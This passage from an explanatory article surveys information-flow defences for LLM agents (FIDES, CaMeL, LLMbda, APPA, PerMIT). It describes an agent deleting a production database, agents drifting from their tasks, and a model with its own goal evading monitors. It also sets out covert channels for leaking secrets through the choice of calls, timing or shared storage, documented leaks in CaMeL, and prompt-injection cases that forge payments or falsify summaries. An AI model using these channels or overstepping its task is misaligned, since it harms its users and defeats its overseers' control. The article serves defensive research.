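| Secret | Bits | Calls needed with 2 choices | With 8 choices | With 200 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether pay rose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A salary in whole pounds, below £262,144 | 18 | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| A cryptographic key | 128 | 128 | 43 | 17 |

Each of these calls is on the permitted list, and none of them contains any secret text. But the figures are upper limits, and a real leak would need several things to go right:

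- The model and the observer must share a code that says which call stands for which bits.
- The observer must see which calls the agent makes and in what order, as the website's owner can from its log of requests.
- They must agree on where the message starts, so that the observer can separate it from the agent's ordinary requests.
- The model must be free to choose. If the user asks for the sports feed, a request for the sports feed carries nothing about the key.

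An attacker who plants text can use it to give the model a code that matches actions to possible values of the secret. The model then has to read that text and the secret in the same context, which FIDES makes harder by hiding untrusted data in variables. A model with its own goal doesn't need the planted text, but it needs an observer who already knows the code or can guess it. A model that merely errs has no code, but its actions can still reveal information, as when it looks up redundancy law just after reading a plan to cut jobs.

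An operator can reduce the channel's capacity by limiting the number of calls. If the agent may make at most ten feed requests after it reads a secret, and can stop early, there are 1 + 8 + 8<sup>2</sup> + … + 8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.2 billion possible sequences. They can carry about 30.2 bits, which leaves nearly 98 bits of the key unknown, too many to guess in practice. Ten calls are still more than enough to reveal somebody's salary.

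### Two leaks in CaMeL

CaMeL tracks some implicit flows. If a plan sends an email only when a customer's bank balance exceeds a threshold, CaMeL's interpreter treats the email as dependent on the balance and blocks the email. However, Garby and colleagues, who built a competing system, describe two ways the information can still leak.

The first involves a branch that the program doesn't take. Computer scientists have known this trick since the 1970s. A plan uses two variables, `tmp` and `rich`, which both start as true and public:

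1. If the balance is above the threshold, set `tmp` to false.
2. If `tmp` is true, set `rich` to false.
3. If `rich` is true, send the email.

| | Balance above the threshold | Balance not above it |
|---|---|---|
| `tmp` after step 1 | False, secret | True, public |
| `rich` after step 2 | True, public | False, public |
| Email | Sent | Not sent |

CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. When the balance is high, the program skips the change to `rich` in step 2, so `rich` keeps its public label even though its value depends on the balance. The check before the email then finds nothing secret.

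A standard remedy is to stop the program whenever a branch that depends on a secret tries to change something public. The plan would then stop at step 1 if the balance is high and run to the end if it is low. The email no longer leaks anything, but anyone who can see whether the plan finished still learns one bit about the balance. Most information-flow systems tolerate this because one bit per run is rarely worth much.

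The second leak allows the one-bit leak to be repeated. When CaMeL's interpreter blocks a plan, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter prompts the model for another. Whether the policy blocks a plan can depend on a secret, and the loop doesn't track that dependence. A series of plans could therefore test a key one bit at a time and recover a 128-bit key in 128 attempts. Garby and colleagues say that CaMeL's developers acknowledge the problem and reduce it by censoring what the model learns about a failed attempt, but without any formal guarantee.

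An outsider would struggle to exploit either leak because CaMeL's privileged model writes the plan without reading untrusted text. A privileged model with its own goal would not face this obstacle, because it writes the plan itself.

### LLMbda

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, that rules out this kind of leak. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions, with operations that prompt a language model, receive its response, copy a conversation for temporary use, and clear a conversation. Developers can use LLMbda to write agents, including ones in which the model responds with a program that LLMbda then runs.

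In LLMbda, every value and conversation has a label. Another label, *pc*, covers whatever has influenced the decision to run the current step. Inside a branch that depends on a secret, *pc* is secret, and so is everything the program computes there. Code written by the model runs with the label of the conversation that produced it. A program may add a message to a conversation only if *pc* ⊑ ℓ, where ℓ is the conversation's label.

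Garby and colleagues illustrate the last rule with a program that tells a model to remember that *x* is false. If a secret bit is true, the program then tells the model to set *x* to true. Finally, it asks for the value of *x*. When the bit is true, LLMbda stops the program before it sends the second message. Letting the message through and relabeling the conversation as secret would not be enough, because when the bit is false there is no second message, so the conversation would remain public and the answer "false" would reveal the bit.

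These rules also close the channel through the eight news feeds, as long as the feed tools accept only public requests. Once a model has read the key, any code it writes in that conversation runs with a secret *pc*, so the tools reject all its requests. Costa and colleagues wanted to avoid this restriction. In LLMbda, a developer can make this less restrictive by having the agent read the key in a temporary copy of the conversation, so that the main conversation stays public.

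### The main theorem

The theorem concerns an observer at level *m*, who sees exactly the values whose labels may flow to *m*. Two starting points, each with a conversation *C* and a program *e*, are indistinguishable to this observer if they differ only in values the observer cannot see. This is written (*C*<sub>0</sub>, *e*<sub>0</sub>) ~<sub>m</sub> (*C*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>1</sub>).

Let *D*<sub>m</sub>(*C*, *e*) be the probability of each result that the observer might see. The probabilities can add up to less than 1, because the program may run forever or LLMbda may stop it, and then there is no result. Ordinary probabilistic noninterference requires indistinguishable starting points to give equal probabilities. LLMbda satisfies a slightly weaker property, *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*:

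(*C*<sub>0</sub>, *e*<sub>0</sub>) ~<sub>m</sub> (*C*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>1</sub>) ⟹ *D*<sub>m</sub>(*C*<sub>0</sub>, *e*<sub>0</sub>) ⌣ *D*<sub>m</sub>(*C*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>1</sub>).

The symbol ⌣ means "compatible with". Probabilities μ and ν are compatible if there is some ω, with a total of at most 1, such that μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every result *q*. Roughly, the runs without a result must be able to account for the whole difference between μ and ν. Suppose an agent answers "yes" or "no" with these probabilities:

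| | "Yes" | "No" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay rose | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Pay did not rise | 40% | 50% | 10% |

The larger value in each column, "yes" and "no", is 50%. These add up to 100%, so the two rows are compatible. If the agent instead said "yes" 70% of the time after a pay rise and 30% of the time otherwise, and "no" the rest of the time, the larger values would add up to 140% and the agent would violate the property.

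An agent that always produces a result has to give exactly the same probabilities whatever the secret is. For other agents, Garby and colleagues prove a limit on the leak:

½ Σ<sub>q</sub> |μ(*q*) − ν(*q*)| ≤ ½ (*f*<sub>μ</sub> + *f*<sub>ν</sub>),

where *f* is the probability of no result. In the table, both sides equal 15%. So if an agent rarely fails to finish, an observer can learn little from the result of one run.

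The proof uses a second version of LLMbda that skips a computation as soon as it becomes secret and substitutes a dummy value. This version can't depend on the secret, so it gives the same probabilities ω for both starting points. It also reaches each visible result at least as often as the real version, because it skips computations that might have failed. So ω is at least as large as both μ and ν, which is what compatibility requires.

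### What the proof covers

Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step. The proof covers every program that a developer or a model can write in LLMbda, and it doesn't assume that the model is honest or that its responses are harmless code. By contrast, Costa and colleagues prove the FIDES guarantee for a particular agent loop, and CaMeL has no comparable theorem. A second LLMbda theorem shows that secrets remain protected even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs and the program marks some of them as trusted.

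The Lean proof also shows that the interpreter that runs the agent produces each result with the probability that the mathematical definition gives. A correct theorem about a language doesn't help much if the software behaves differently, and both of CaMeL's leaks were in the software.

The guarantee still depends on several assumptions:

- Developers label every source correctly and put the right checks in every tool.
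- The program contains all its data sources. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would allow interaction with outside data and tools.
- Each model response is a random draw that depends only on the conversation so far. This is needed for the result about the interpreter.
- The code that contacts the model over the network works as expected, since it lies outside the proof.

The theorem also allows a program to leak information through whether it finishes. LLMbda prevents a loop from exploiting this leak repeatedly, but only if the developer puts the loop inside the program. If an operator restarts a blocked agent by hand and an outsider can see this, the outsider learns another bit each time.

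### The banking test

To test the language, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori avoids CaMeL's problem with retries by having the model test its plan on invented data, where reading any file returns the same placeholder text. The model revises the plan until it runs without errors, then writes a final version for the real account. The earlier attempts can't reveal anything about the real data because they never used it.

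The test ran each combination of 16 user tasks and 9 attacks three times on each of three models, for a total of 1,296 runs. Randori resisted the attack in all but two. In about two-thirds of the combinations, the attack needed a tool or file that the user's task gave no reason to use, so a plan fixed in advance was enough to stop it. The remaining combinations are a better test of the labels, and both failures were among their 423 runs.

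Both failures occurred with GPT-5.2, on the same combination of task and attack. The user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori's plan marked the details from the file as trusted, as LLMbda allows, and paid the attacker. Preventing the agent from marking data as trusted stops this attack, but also stops the agent from paying a genuine bill from a file.

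Without attacks, the agents completed these shares of the user tasks:

| Agent | Policy checks | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | On | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| CaMeL | Off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL | On | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Randori does about as well as CaMeL without checks, although with only 16 tasks the margins of error are around 20 percentage points either way. It outperforms CaMeL with checks by more, but that comparison isn't entirely fair because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. CaMeL with checks also blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

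These results show that an agent with a machine-checked guarantee can do useful work. They provide little evidence about implicit flows, because the benchmark measures resistance to planted instructions, such as an order to send money. None of the attacks was designed to recover a secret from the agent's choice of harmless calls, so the claim that LLMbda protects against such leaks rests on the theorem.

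### Channels outside the model

A proof of noninterference applies only to the observations it includes. Costa and colleagues explicitly leave out timing and the length of network packets. An agent can send a bit without changing a public request by waiting one second before the request to signal 0 and two seconds to signal 1. An eavesdropper can usually see roughly how long an encrypted message is. The theorem for LLMbda doesn't cover timing either, since it concerns only a program's results.

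Shared storage is another such channel. Two agents that cannot message each other may still use the same disk or cache. One can pass a bit to the other by choosing whether to create a file with a meaningless name. The second agent reads the bit by checking whether the file exists, even if it has no permission to open it. Free disk space can work the same way. An operator can model some of these channels by treating the shared disk as a sink for one agent and a source for the other, but only after noticing that the agents share it.

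## Over-restriction and the exceptions that relieve it

Suppose the salary agent finishes its report, and the user then asks it to email a caterer about Friday's lunch. The email has nothing to do with pay, but the spreadsheet is still in the model's context, so the email gets the same label as the salaries. The monitor then blocks it because the caterer isn't on the pay team.

This is *label creep*, the build-up of restrictive labels until they block useful calls. It happens because combining labels can add restrictions but never remove them. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for recovering from such blocks. It also proves that a label consisting of a set of readers and a level of trust can tighten only a limited number of times. With 40 possible readers and two levels of trust, the limit is 41, by which point nobody may read what the agent writes. The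 paper also proves that further reading can't lift the block, so an agent that has read the salaries can't remove the restriction by reading a hundred public documents.

The user could start a new conversation for the lunch order. This works if the agent remembers nothing from the old one, but it doesn't help with a task that needs both the salaries and a message to an outsider. FIDES delays the problem by hiding restricted data in variables, though its checks still block many legitimate tasks.

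### Dividing the work among agents

An operator can also use several agents, so that the one that orders lunch never sees the salaries. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated, without a language model, how much this helps. Most of the tests used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, in which some calls needed the results of others. The simulator divided the calls among the agents, marked some calls as sensitive, and passed results along the connections between agents. An agent that received sensitive data, even just to pass it on, kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task.

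Gregory and colleagues measure *utility loss* as

(calls that introduce a sensitive label or run under one) / (all calls).

This measure is only a proxy for lost usefulness. It doesn't count failed tasks, because a call under a sensitive label may still go through, as an email to the payroll team would.

A single agent gives a useful comparison. If it makes *n* calls in random order and *b* of them are sensitive, the first sensitive call comes on average at position (*n* + 1)/(*b* + 1), and every call from there on counts as a loss. The expected loss is therefore

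*b*(*n* + 1) / (*n*(*b* + 1)).

With 20 calls, one sensitive call makes 52.5% of them sensitive on average, and four make 84% sensitive.

The simulation compared nine ways of connecting several agents: a full mesh, a ring, a star with a coordinator in the middle, a hierarchy, and five random networks. Loss was lower in denser networks, meaning those with a larger share of the possible direct links. The rank correlation between density and loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser network always had lower loss. Sparse networks lose more because data often passes through agents that don't need it, and those agents pick up its label. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than an ideal network in which data always travels directly to the agent that needs it. The hierarchy lost about 4 points more and the ring about 3.

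The correlation comes from only nine networks and invented tasks, so its direction is more reliable than its size. Dense networks also take more work to guard, since a full mesh of five agents has 10 links to monitor and one of 20 has 190.

Grouping the sensitive tools in a few agents, such as one that handles all the banking, reduced the loss in every arrangement. Using more agents also reduced it. But some loss remained even in the ideal network, because an agent that has received sensitive data keeps the label no matter how directly the data arrived. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't solve label creep and that operators also need a safe way to loosen labels.

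### Finding out what influenced an output

The lunch order gets the same label as the salaries only because the software can't tell that the salaries had no effect on it. The method by Siddiqui and others (2024) has the model write the order again without the spreadsheet, then sends that version if it is much the same as the first.

That version can't contain a copied salary, because the model had no salaries to copy. The guarantee about explicit flows therefore still holds, as long as the labels on the remaining messages are right. A small implicit flow remains, because the software used the spreadsheet to decide that it could be left out. If the salaries had changed the order, the software would have kept them and the monitor would have blocked the email. A caterer who knows how the system works could infer from the email's arrival that the salaries made little difference to the order.

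*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, geometric information flow, for measuring how much a passage influences a language model's output, instead of only deciding whether it does. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. GIF estimates how much the probabilities of the model's next word change when the embeddings of one passage change slightly. In one example, an agent screens job applicants, and a CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the planted instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. An operator could set a policy that blocks the recommendation when a stranger's text has this much influence on it.

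To define the measure, let *U* be a small random change to the passage's embeddings, with variance τ, and let *Y* be the next word (more exactly, the next token). The true flow is the mutual information *I*(*U*; *Y*), which is how much an observer of *Y* learns about *U*. This is too hard to compute for a large model. So Štorek and colleagues replace the model with a simpler one that responds in the same way to very small changes. Its information flow has a formula,

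GIF(τ) = ½ log det(*I* + τ*AA*<sup>T</sup>),

where *I* is the identity matrix and the matrix *A* records how strongly each small change to the passage moves the probabilities. They prove, with a proof checked in Lean, that

*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ GIF(τ) + *o*(τ) as τ → 0,

where *o*(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ.

This guarantee is much weaker than noninterference because it covers only tiny changes around one prompt. Suppose an agent reads that someone earns £80,000 and writes "above £50,000". A tiny change to the embedding of "£80,000" wouldn't change that answer, so GIF might measure almost no flow. But the answer does reveal something about the salary, because it would have been different for someone earning £30,000. The operator also has to decide how many bits of flow to allow, and some information can still leak below that limit.

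GIF may still be a good detector. In tests on three benchmarks and six models, it found nearly all the violations, though this doesn't rule out many false alarms. It worked best when a small language model judged which of the flagged flows to let through. This combination matched or beat GPT-5.5 judging alone, at less than an eightieth of the cost. The theorem doesn't cover the judge's decisions. It also doesn't cover measuring flows in a small model and applying the results to one up to 200 times larger, although this worked in the tests.

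### Loosening a label on purpose

Even with better tracking, the sentence "our pay is close to the market median" would still be restricted, because it derives from the salaries. If the company wants to publish it, somebody has to decide to release it. This is *declassification*, a deliberate loosening of a confidentiality label. The counterpart for integrity is *endorsement*, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. For example, a company endorses the account number on a supplier's invoice when it pays the bill.

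Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands, who co-wrote the LLMbda paper, classify declassification by what information is released, who releases it, where in the system, and when. A company might answer these four questions as follows for the sentence about the median.

| Question | A narrow answer | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Only the comparison with the market median | The agent releases the whole pay table |
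| Who? | The head of the pay team | A planted instruction causes the release |
| Where? | Only the tool that posts to the jobs page | The agent emails the comparison to a competitor |
| When? | After the annual pay review | Staff read about the review before it ends |

For endorsement, an operator should also know which value the system will trust, who vouches for it, for which tool and for how long.

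*Robust declassification*, which Zdancewic and Myers proposed in 2001, requires that attackers who tamper with untrusted data can't make the system release more than it otherwise would. If a sentence planted on the benchmark page could make the agent publish individual salaries instead of the median, the release would not be robust.

Costa and colleagues point out that allowing exceptions to the recipient rule only in trusted contexts provides a form of robustness, since planted text can't have caused the disclosure. But a model in a trusted context can still misread a distribution list or try to leak the salaries deliberately, so robustness protects against only one of the three adversaries.

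### Small answers

FIDES also makes an exception for answers too short to carry a planted instruction. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and add a meeting to the calendar if one of them requests it. The planner's next step depends on whether there is a request, but opening the emails would make its context untrusted. So it has the isolated model answer the question, and the software restricts the answer to "yes" or "no". The planner opens only this answer. If it is "yes", the isolated model extracts the meeting details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading.

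The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records whether it is yes-or-no, a choice from a list, or free text. An operator can write a policy that lets the agent act on an untrusted yes-or-no answer but not on untrusted free text. The stranger who wrote the email then has at most one bit of influence over what the planner does next.

These bits add up, as they do when a model leaks a secret through its choice of calls. Twenty yes-or-no answers can select one of 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 options. Suppose an agent chooses from a directory of a million suppliers by asking twenty yes-or-no questions about a web page. The policy allows each answer, but whoever controls the page can steer the agent to any supplier.

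The labels in FIDES don't record the build-up. Joining a label with itself gives the same label, so a context with twenty yes-or-no answers has the same type as a context with one. An operator who wants to limit the total needs a monitor that counts the answers. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them, so those tests don't show how well this exception works.

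Even a single well-formed answer can do harm if it is false. Suppose the isolated model is asked "has the manager approved this invoice?" and a sentence in the invoice makes it answer "yes". That answer carries only one bit, but it may be enough to get the attacker paid.

### Restricted exits in APPA

Kravchenko and colleagues use a similar restriction but are more explicit about its limits. When an APPA agent needs to read something risky, it can open a branch, a temporary copy of the conversation. Before the branch reads anything, the main agent fixes the form of the answer. The answer may contain yes-or-no values, numbers within a range, or choices from a closed list, but no free text. In their example, a support agent sends a branch to read a public bug report, and the branch returns a ticket number, severity and component name. The software checks the form of the answer and discards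 the rest of the branch.

A branch starts with the main conversation's label. If it started with a clean label, an agent that had read the salaries could open a branch and send them out from there. Discarding a branch doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

The check on the form "declassifies nothing", as Kravchenko and colleagues put it, and it doesn't make the answer true. The answer stays untrusted unless the operator has written a rule to accept it. This seems right, because the operator then has to consider what harm a false answer could do. For example, a wrong severity may delay a repair, and a false "approved" may result in a payment to a fraudster.

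They tested APPA on 20 office scenarios with three models. It completed between 88% and 90% of the tasks, and none of the attacks succeeded in 600 runs. With one of the models, they also removed parts of the system:

| Version of APPA | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 0 |
| Without branches | 56.5% | 0 |
| Without advice on how to clear a block | 35% | 0 |

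The exceptions therefore recovered much of the lost work without letting in any of the attacks tested. The 600 runs repeat the same 20 scenarios, so they are less varied than 600 separate scenarios would be. APPA also did far better than two setups based on FIDES, but Kravchenko and colleagues configured those setups themselves and acknowledge that the policies omitted several rules the scenarios tested.

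They didn't use AgentDojo, partly because current frontier models resist its planted instructions even without a defence. A defence that allows no attacks on that benchmark may now be no better than no defence.

### Endorsement inside a program

In LLMbda, the programming language designed by Garby and colleagues, a developer marks data as trusted with the `endorse` command. In one of their examples, an agent has a model read an email and choose a category for it, then uses the category as the subject line of a reply. The email tool would normally reject the category because it comes from a stranger's email. The program therefore checks that the category is on a fixed list and then endorses it. If the list has eight categories, the stranger can influence at most 3 bits of the subject line.

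An exception for one purpose may weaken protection for another. Marking a summary of the salaries as trusted should not also make it public. LLMbda prevents this by splitting each label into an integrity part and a confidentiality part. If data has label (*i*, *s*) and the program endorses it at integrity *i*′, the new label is

*pc* ⊔ (*i*′, *s*),

where *pc* is the label of whatever influenced the decision to run this step. The confidentiality part *s* stays the same. Including *pc* means that a program can't hide a secret in its choice of what to endorse.

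Garby and colleagues prove that this works, in what they call the *insulated* version of their main theorem. They consider an observer who ignores integrity and may see any data whose confidentiality label permits it. The main theorem's limit on leaks still holds for this observer, whatever an attacker writes in the untrusted inputs and whatever the program endorses. Swapping the two parts of the label gives a declassification command that leaves integrity protected.

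The theorem does not show that endorsed data is trustworthy. The banking agent, Randori, paid an attacker because it had endorsed a forged payment request. However, we would expect banning endorsement to make the agent less useful. With a ban, the share of banking tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another, though these differences are well within the margin of error.

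In Randori, the model decides what to endorse when it writes its plan. Planted text can't influence this decision, because the model hasn't read any outside data yet. But a model that misjudges a source can endorse the wrong thing, and a model with its own goal can do so deliberately. Because endorsement is an explicit command, a reviewer can search the plan for every use of it.

### Asking a person

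The operator can instead have a person make the decision. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents with long-term memory, where a web page read on Monday may influence a payment on Friday. As in the dual-LLM pattern, the main model sees only references to untrusted memories, and an isolated model searches their contents. To release a value, the user must confirm it on a screen that shows the exact value, its source and the user's original request.

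Their first theorem is that every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool. The second concerns two runs in which the user types the same things and the model makes the same random choices, but the untrusted memories differ. If the confirmation screens and the user's decisions are also the same, the main model behaves identically in both runs. An attacker can therefore influence the main model only through what the user sees. Both theorems assume that the screen displays values faithfully.

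PerMIT reduces the problem to one decision by the user, who can still get it wrong. In the paper, trust "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness". Both theorems still hold when a user confirms a false account number and so authorises a payment to the wrong person.

A confirmation also covers more than the user may realise, because it applies to a value and a tool, whatever the other values in the call. If a user confirms a payment of £40 to a plumber and later one of £4,000 to a builder, PerMIT records both amounts and both accounts as confirmed for the payment tool, so the agent can then pay the plumber £4,000 without asking again.

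Some systems grant narrower permissions. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a person who releases sensitive data approves one exact message, derived from particular versions of its sources, from one sender to one destination. The release can be used only once and doesn't change the labels on the data. An approval in APPA likewise covers one exact call. If PerMIT worked this way, the agent would have to ask before paying the plumber £4,000, but the user would also have to approve the plumber's ordinary bill every month.

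The number of questions matters because people stop reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. In its account of auto mode, Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But if one request in a thousand is harmful, someone who approves everything without looking is right 99.9% of the time and has little reason to stay alert.

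Web browsers provide better evidence. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), which Kravchenko and colleagues cite, recorded how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings. Users continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate but only about a third of Firefox's. For malware and phishing, they continued past about a quarter of Chrome's warnings and a tenth of Firefox's. So people do not ignore all warnings, and a warning's design seems to make a large difference.

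This supports the reply that agents should ask fewer, better-timed questions. APPA checks calls against its policy first, and when it blocks one, it reports what would clear the block. If completing an earlier step or removing the confidential part of a message is enough, nobody needs to approve an exception. Kravchenko and colleagues also describe Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that shows the planner the labels and policies so it can look for a plan that avoids a violation.

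PerMIT asks fewer questions by remembering users' answers and letting users share them. Once enough users have confirmed a shared memory for a particular tool, others can use it with that tool without being asked. Jiang, Bai and colleagues prove that as a community grows, it becomes less likely to approve poisoned memories, and the average user has no more to check. Their assumptions include a limit on how many identities an attacker controls. In a test with up to 90 agents, the community approved none of the poisoned memories attackers tried to insert directly.

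These agents worked without people, and PerMIT's other main security test used automated checkers, so neither test measures whether users pay more attention when asked fewer questions. Kravchenko and colleagues leave approval fatigue to future work. The browser study makes such an effect plausible, but a browser warning usually concerns one website, whereas an agent may ask someone to judge a payment or a message whose background they haven't read.

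## Harm that breaks no data-flow rule

An agent can obey every rule about who may read data and who may have influenced it and still do damage, as the salary agent did when it mistook monthly pay for annual pay. A confidentiality rule limits explicit flows whatever the model intends. An integrity rule works against planted text, but it doesn't stop a model that errs or pursues its own goal while acting on trusted input.

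### Why the two kinds of rule differ

Once the salary spreadsheet is in the model's context, the recipient rule blocks any email the model writes to people outside the pay team. It does so whether the model is following a planted instruction, has misread the distribution list or is trying to expose the salaries, because the label and addresses the monitor checks are the same in each case.

Microsoft gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't authorised to see those figures yet. After the agent has read both, anything it writes has the readers

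{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so it can't send Marco a reply without approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, he would be among the readers and the reply could go out.

An integrity rule does not depend on the model's reasons for an action, which is a weakness when the model does harm using only trusted data. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a £40 bill recorded in the company's own accounts, and the model enters £400. The consequential-action rule in FIDES allows a payment if the call and its arguments are trusted. The model has read only trusted data, so £400 counts as trusted and the rule allows the payment.

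Let *x* be everything in the context and *M*(*x*) the call that model *M* requests. The call's label is the join of the labels in *x*, so it stays the same if the operator replaces a careful model with a careless or hostile one. The operator can use the label and the list of recipients to check whether restricted data would reach the wrong reader, but not whether *M*(*x*) is a sensible thing to do.

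A confidentiality rule therefore forbids a harmful outcome, while an integrity rule forbids only one cause of harmful outcomes, namely influence from untrusted sources.

Labels offer no useful way to control an aim that a model acquired in training. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trusted, along with the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions. If an operator extended the integrity rule to the model by labeling it untrusted, everything it wrote would be untrusted too, and the consequential-action rule would block every payment, including the correct ones.

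The table pairs each of the three adversaries with each of the three kinds of check. The last two rows assume the agent has read only trusted data.

| Adversary | Permission check | Integrity rule | Confidentiality rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model steered by planted text | Limits the damage. The attacker can't cause a call outside the permitted set but can use any call in it. | Stops attacks that need to change a call or a checked argument, because the planted text is untrusted. Unchecked text can still be false. | Stops explicit leaks, because data keeps its label whoever chose the call. It does nothing about deletions or false payments. |
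| A model that errs | Limits the damage. A mistaken use of a permitted call goes through. | Doesn't help, because every input to the mistake was trusted. | Stops explicit leaks, because the monitor checks the actual recipients, whatever the model believed about them. |
| A model with its own goal | Limits the damage, but the model can look for the permitted sequence that best serves its goal. | Doesn't help, because the goal came from training and has no label. | Stops explicit leaks, because the model can't remove labels from what it has read. It can still send signals through its choice of calls. |

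The results in the confidentiality column depend on the monitor enforcing the recipient rule every time. The email policy in the FIDES tests waived that rule in trusted contexts, and so does a sample policy that Microsoft publishes for posting to a chat channel. If an operator treated colleagues' emails as trusted and used such a policy for email, Alex's agent could send Marco the sales figures without asking anyone. An operator who worries about mistakes as well as attackers should enforce the recipient rule in trusted contexts too.

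### Deleting a production database

In an example from *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), an operator asks a coding agent to fix a server that has run out of storage, and the agent runs `rm -rf /production/database/`, which deletes the company's live database. The paper argues that researchers should define agent security by who authorised what, instead of by whether an action looks harmful.

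The call frees some storage, and it is in the permitted set if the agent has permission to use the command line. If the agent has read only the operator's request and the server's own disk report, its context is trusted. No data leaves the company, so a confidentiality rule would not block the call.

Siu and colleagues distinguish two failures that could lead to this command. In *capability misuse*, the agent is still trying to fix the storage problem but takes an action the task doesn't justify. In *task drift*, the agent has changed its objective without permission, for example from freeing storage to destroying data. Drift doesn't have to be malicious. In another of their examples, a support agent investigating why one user can't log in decides the password policy is at fault and starts changing the rules for other users.

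An agent may also widen its work without drifting. Siu and colleagues say that an agent debugging a login fault is refining the task if it updates a related security library, but has drifted if it moves on to speeding up unrelated database queries.

Distinguishing capability misuse from task drift could help developers repair an agent. They might respond to capability misuse by teaching the agent to check what a directory contains, whereas after task drift they need to find out why it abandoned its instructions. The distinction is less useful for monitoring, because the command is the same in both cases. Siu and colleagues concede that separating the two failures requires modelling the agent's intent.

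A monitor that only checked whether each action served the agent's current objective would also make a bad mistake. If the agent had adopted data destruction as its objective, deleting the database would serve that objective very well. Siu and colleagues therefore want systems to check four things at every step:

- whether an authorised source issued the command,
- whether the agent's objective is authorised,
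- whether the action serves that objective,
- whether information stays within its permitted boundaries.

Integrity labels help with the source of the command, and confidentiality labels help with the boundaries. For the objective and the action, Siu and colleagues mostly point to language-model judges and similar guardrails. These can catch many bad actions, but they can also be wrong, so nobody can prove the kind of guarantee for them that labels have. A model with its own goal could also describe its actions in terms of the authorised task, making them harder to judge.

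### Changing a password on too little evidence

An integrity rule can even favour a badly informed decision over a well-informed one. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks an agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues describe what happened when FIDES attempted this:

1. The agent fetched the recent transactions.
2. The model could see the amounts and dates, which had trusted labels. FIDES hid an untrusted subject line in a variable.
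3. The model judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was high.
4. It changed the password without opening the subject line.

FIDES allowed the change because the context was still trusted. The benchmark counted the task as a success and nobody came to harm, but the model had guessed. If the large payment had been the user's rent, the subject line might have explained it, and the agent would have changed the password unnecessarily.

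If the model had opened the subject line, its context would have become untrusted and the monitor would have blocked the password change. So the agent could act on the amount alone, but not after looking at the rest of the evidence. This restriction makes sense because an attacker could write an instruction in a subject line. The downside is that the rule allows decisions based on very little evidence.

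Costa and colleagues observed other guesses in a simpler agent that hides untrusted data and cannot read it. When asked for the price of a New Year's gift, this agent couldn't see what any payment was for, so it gave the amount of the only payment made on 1 January. It also recommended the correct hotel without seeing any ratings. Costa and colleagues would prefer an agent that stops and asks for more information.

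The trusted label on the amounts is questionable too. Anyone who sends money to the user chooses the amount, so a stranger might be able to trigger a password change by making an unusually large payment.

### Falsifying a summary without changing a call

Planted text can also do harm without changing what the agent does. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails about a building project and send the summary to the manager. FIDES would handle this as follows:

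`read_emails(number=3)` → `query_llm("Summarise", #emails)` → `send_message(to=manager, message=#summary)`

A supplier has hidden a sentence in one email telling any AI system to report the late materials as delivered. The isolated model follows the instruction, and the manager books builders who will have no materials. The agent makes the same calls to the same recipient as it would without the hidden sentence, and only the contents of `#summary` differ. The manager makes the harmful decision, and no monitor checks it.

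An operator could prevent this by requiring the message text to be trusted as well as the recipient. But an accurate summary of the same emails would also be untrusted, so the monitor would block that too. The label records only that outsiders may have influenced the text, not whether they made it false.

Costa and colleagues don't defend against attacks that only alter text, because these neither change what the planner does nor break confidentiality. They say preventing such attacks is possible but could make the agent much less useful. The altered text keeps its untrusted label, so the software could display a warning with it. That would give the manager a reason to ring the supplier before booking anyone. But if nearly every summary has the same warning, the manager will probably stop noticing it.

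### The UK AI Security Institute's test

A mistaken deletion is at least easy to recognise as a mistake. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, saw agents use access it had deliberately given them in a more troubling way.

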